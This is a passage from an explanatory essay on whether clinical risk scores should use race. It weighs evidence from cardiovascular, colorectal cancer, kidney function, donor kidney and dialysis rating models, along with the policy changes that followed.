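The gain was largest for the groups whose risk the group-blind score estimated least accurately: Black people for cardiovascular disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer. But it did not exceed 17 per 10,000 in any group.

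These figures are based on the assumption that the scores using race are correct, but the Pooled Cohort Equations, used for cardiovascular disease, overestimated risk in every racial group. They are also based on the assumption that treatment helps each group equally, and race could matter more if it does not. But a developer who refitted a group-blind score could add features that carry some of the same information as race, and would then lose less by leaving race out.

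Taking race into account adds much more benefit in polar decisions, where patients compete for scarce treatment, because the threshold is then far above the point where treatment stops being worthwhile. Suppose only people with a cardiovascular risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could have statins. A group-aware score would add about 80 per 10,000 to the net benefit for Black people, on top of 533 from the group-blind score. Coots and colleagues found that this more accurate score would give more of the limited supply to high-risk Black patients and less to lower-risk patients in the other groups.

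### Four models for cancer that comes back

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compares most of these modelling choices on the same patients. Khor and colleagues followed 4,230 people in southern California after surgery for colorectal cancer. Within three years, the cancer had returned in 9.5% of White patients and in 12.5% to 13.8% of patients in the other racial and ethnic groups. Doctors would closely follow patients whose predicted risk was at least 5%.

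The first model left race out. The second included race and an interaction between race and cancer stage. The third included interactions between race and every feature, and the fourth was a separate model for each racial group. A model's standardized net benefit is its net benefit divided by the greatest possible net benefit.

| | No race | Race term and one interaction | All interactions | Separate models |
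|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Largest gap in false negative rates, in points | 8.9 | 7.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Largest gap in false positive rates, in points | 5.6 | 17.8 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Standardized net benefit: White | 62.7% | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Standardized net benefit: Black | 72.5% | 70.9% | 72.4% | 71.4% |
| Standardized net benefit: Hispanic | 65.2% | 66.2% | 63.0% | 63.8% |
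| Standardized net benefit: Asian and Pacific Islander | 65.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 63.8% |

The model with one interaction had the best calibration across groups. Without race, the calibration slope for Black patients was 1.51, so their scores understated the difference between low and high risk. With the race term and the interaction, the slope was 1.09. But the third model's slope for Asian and Pacific Islander patients was 0.58, so it greatly exaggerated the differences in risk among them. Only about 60 of these patients had a recurrence, too few to estimate a full set of weights.

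Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients. The calibration results support this conclusion, but the net benefits are mixed. Adding race improved decisions for Hispanic and Asian patients and made them slightly worse for Black and White patients. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5%, higher than any of the four models. The study gives no confidence intervals for these net benefits, and differences of one or two points in groups this small may be noise. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* is therefore better evidence against fitting too many interactions than for or against using race.

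### The case for using every predictor

The economists Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that a doctor should use any recorded fact that improves the prediction, and that race is no exception. Their proof starts with patients who have the same features X. A doctor who does not know their group must choose one treatment for all of them, whichever is best at their average risk. A doctor who knows the group can choose the best treatment for each one. The second doctor can always do what the first does, so on average her patients cannot be worse off. The gain is

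share of patients whose best treatment changes × average gain for those patients.

In the earlier example with the uninformative feature, at a threshold of 15%, knowing the group lets 200 patients whose real risk is 10% avoid treatment. This is worth 0.059 true positives per patient, or about 12 in total. The proof requires only that the probability of disease changes with race, so it holds even if race does not cause the disease and is not a good measure of anything in particular.

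Manski and colleagues also consider the objection that race predicts illness because of racism. They split the problem into two periods. The first is the time to deal with the causes of unequal health, when society can spend money on housing, income or preventive care. In the second, a doctor faces a patient whose risk already reflects that history, and the doctor still does best by estimating that risk accurately.

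The argument follows from its assumptions, but these leave out much of what can go wrong. One assumption is that the doctor knows the true risk in each group, but Suriyakumar and colleagues show that a fitted model that uses group information can do worse for a group than one that doesn't. The argument also depends on the model predicting the real outcome. If it predicts a proxy, adding race can move scores the wrong way. A third assumption is that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's, so the argument doesn't cover organs or hospital beds. When places are limited, better information still raises the total benefit, but one group's gain can be another's loss. The proof also does not count any harm from using race, such as offence or stigma.

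### The case against race correction

In 2020 Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones published a prominent criticism of clinical formulas that adjust for race. Manski and colleagues quote their main complaint, that many of these formulas "may direct more attention or resources to white patients". One of their examples is FRAX, which estimates the risk of a broken bone and has separate American versions for Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients. It estimates a lower risk for Black patients than for otherwise similar patients in the other groups, so doctors may be slower to treat Black patients for thin bones. FRAX's defenders reply that Black patients get less treatment even at the same estimated risk, and that nobody could detect this gap without an accurate estimate.

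A race term can also raise Black patients' scores. The older heart risk calculator gave them a higher risk than other patients with the same features, and KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes the concern that doctors might prescribe them too many statins. The complaint that race correction favours White patients therefore does not apply to every formula. The important questions are whether the correction is accurate and whether patients want a high score or a correct one.

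Another critic, Briggs, accepts that the best decision uses every relevant fact but denies that race is like other facts, because race stands in for so many causes, most of them probably social. This is a good reason to expect a race term to work poorly in new populations. If the term reflects access to care in one city, it may be wrong in another, just as a weight for family history from one population might not suit Black patients who know more about their relatives' health. Manski and colleagues would answer that an imperfect stand-in is better than nothing until someone measures the causes. This is true only if the developer has checked the term on patients like those who will get the score. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, Vyas and her co-authors also ask doctors to check whether a race correction rests on robust evidence, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions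 suggest.

Fewer of these objections apply to sex, which divides the data into two large groups and seems to be part of the mechanism in heart disease and diabetes. But the results for women over 60 in the sleep apnoea data show that a developer should still test a sex term separately in each patient group.

### Using race to decide how much a feature counts

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman proposes a narrower use of race. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among White defendants but not among Black defendants, a tool given each defendant's race could count housing only for White defendants. This interaction between race and housing would stop the tool from penalizing Black defendants for a factor that doesn't predict whether they will reoffend.

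Hellman argues that American courts do not treat every use of a racial category as unequal treatment on grounds of race, so using race to choose which other facts count may well be lawful. Many developers assume that American law forbids taking race or sex into account. Hellman's argument concerns constitutional law, and other rules may be stricter. Dwork and colleagues point out that some jurisdictions forbid using different weights for different groups in decisions such as hiring.

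In medicine, family history of colorectal cancer is the obvious candidate for a feature whose weight might be adjusted by race. But Black participants in the study by Zink and colleagues had a higher baseline risk. A developer who used race only to adjust the weight of family history would have missed that difference, and Black patients' scores would still have been too low.

### Kidney function and the transplant list

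Estimates of kidney function show how a race term can harm patients and what can replace it. Doctors estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Until recently, the usual equations raised the estimate for Black patients, on the assumption that they have more muscle and therefore more creatinine at the same kidney function.

A higher estimate of kidney function means a later place in the queue for a transplant. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that American patients can start to build up waiting time once their estimate falls to 20 millilitres a minute, adjusted for body size. If the race term adds 16%, a Black patient reaches 20 only when her estimate without the term has fallen to about 17.2. If her kidney function falls by two units a year, she joins the queue 1.4 years later than a White patient with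 the same blood test. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how the calculation delayed Black patients' transplants for years.

In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organizations recommended estimating kidney function with a creatinine equation refitted without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, then banned race from the kidney function estimates used for listing. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations*, the ban took effect on 27 July 2022, and a later policy lets Black patients already on the list claim the waiting time they would have had without the race term.

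HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports on a March 2026 study of what followed the policy change. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 patients got waiting time back, a median of 1.7 years, and transplants among Black candidates increased. In ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*, a commentator said that this did not reduce transplants for other groups, but that getting onto the list at all remains the main obstacle. The study was not randomized, so other changes may have contributed to the increase.

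Many eligible patients received no extra time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* identified 274 Black patients who qualified at one transplant centre. Only 109 received extra time, and 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to prove they were eligible.

The better access does not show that the race term was inaccurate. Chi-yuan Hsu, the head of nephrology at the University of California, San Francisco, wanted race out of the equation, but told Popular Science that the term had given more accurate estimates for African Americans in particular. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing race made the equation underestimate Black patients' kidney function. An underestimate helps a patient who needs a transplant, but it may also lead doctors to withhold the diabetes drug metformin from that patient or lower a dose of chemotherapy. Hospitals may also turn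 away a healthy Black person who wants to donate a kidney.

Doctors can largely avoid this dilemma by measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Manski and colleagues cite research in which race added nothing to estimates based on cystatin C, while many of the race-free equations based on creatinine misclassified more patients than equations with a race term. People with the same cystatin C result have the same expected kidney function whatever their race, so the shared mapping holds again. However, laboratories still measure creatinine much more widely.

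### Scoring the donated kidney

OPTN also took race out of the index that ranks donated kidneys by how long they are likely to last. The old version marked down kidneys from Black donors. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* looked at the first year after the change. The share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%.

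After the change, surgeons used a larger share of Black donors' kidneys overall but a smaller share within every rating band, including falls from 78.9% to 72.6% in the large middle band and from 37.0% to 34.4% in the worst one. The overall share rose because surgeons use far more kidneys from the better bands, and the proportion of these kidneys in the worst band fell from 36% to 20%. Kidneys that moved up were probably less attractive on other grounds than those already in the band, which would explain the falls within bands. The figures show that a score's label affects what doctors do with an organ, but they don't measure whether the extra kidneys worked as well as the new ratings implied.

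### PREVENT and the heart guidelines

The change in cardiology affected many more people. In March 2026 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which used race, with PREVENT. A doctor writing in Undark (*Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*) recalls having to guess or ask each patient's race to complete the old calculation, and concludes that the science became more accurate once race was removed.

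PREVENT is more accurate than the old equations, but the removal of race is not necessarily the reason. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two on 298,276 patients and found that the old equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's calibration slopes were close to 1. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, also found that PREVENT was better calibrated in a sample representing the American population. But an error that affects every group is unlikely to come from the race term alone, and PREVENT also uses much newer data and includes kidney function. Measuring what race contributes would require fitting PREVENT with and without it on the same patients.

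The developers did try to capture some of what race might stand for. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, doctors can add an index of social deprivation, based on where the patient lives, as well as haemoglobin A1c and a urine test for kidney damage.

Some differences between groups remain. Au and colleagues calculated PREVENT's mean calibration, the ratio of predicted to observed risk, for patients in southern California. The ratio should be 1, but it was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients. On average, the same score therefore corresponded to a real risk about 1.4 times as high for White patients as for Asian patients. Among Asian groups, the ratio ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian patients to 1.39 for Korean patients. Korean and Chinese patients had the highest ratios and the lowest rates of disease, which suggests that PREVENT overestimates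 their risk.

A factor of 1.4 matters most near the statin thresholds of 3% and 5%. But if the pattern in the other cardiovascular study holds, correcting it would change the decision for only a few in every hundred patients, and most of them would have little to gain or lose. The figures from Au and colleagues also show that a single "Asian" term would correct the scores poorly, because it would treat Korean and Southeast Asian patients alike.

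### What the rules now require

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that more and more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that use race. The clearest national requirement still applies to kidney transplants, where OPTN (2024) forbids estimates of kidney function that include a race variable. A 2024 federal anti-discrimination rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify other tools that use race or sex and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not ban those tools. Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (2026) says federal requirements are being narrowed and offers criteria that health systems can use to decide when a model should keep race or ancestry.

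### Dialysis ratings after Medicare stopped asking

Removing race from a score is different from no longer recording patients' race. In July 2025 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, stopped collecting race and ethnicity on several forms, including the one for patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Medicare had used this information to rate dialysis centres, which filter the blood of people whose kidneys no longer work. The rating compares the number of patients who die at a centre with the number expected from their age, illnesses and other characteristics.

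Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) reports how the ratings of 6,895 dialysis centres from 2017 to 2020 would have changed if they had been calculated without race and ethnicity. Among the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved into a better category, as did nearly 22% of the centres with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved into a worse category.

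The direction of the change implies that the old formula predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among similar patients of other races. Suppose a centre has 20 deaths, and the formula predicts 18 with race and 21 without it. Removing race moves the centre from 11% more deaths than predicted to 5% fewer, although its care has not changed.

Which rating is fairer depends on why the expected numbers differ. If Black patients on dialysis really survive longer for reasons unrelated to the centre, the new rating would hide poor care at centres that treat many of them. If the difference comes from who survives long enough to start dialysis, or from errors in the other features, the old rating may have been too harsh on those centres. Brown University reports that Medicare has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

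Medicare's decision also makes this kind of question harder to answer. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend collecting race even when a model does not use it, because otherwise nobody can check how well the model works for each group. The researchers could compare the two sets of dialysis ratings only because Medicare still recorded patients' race in those years.
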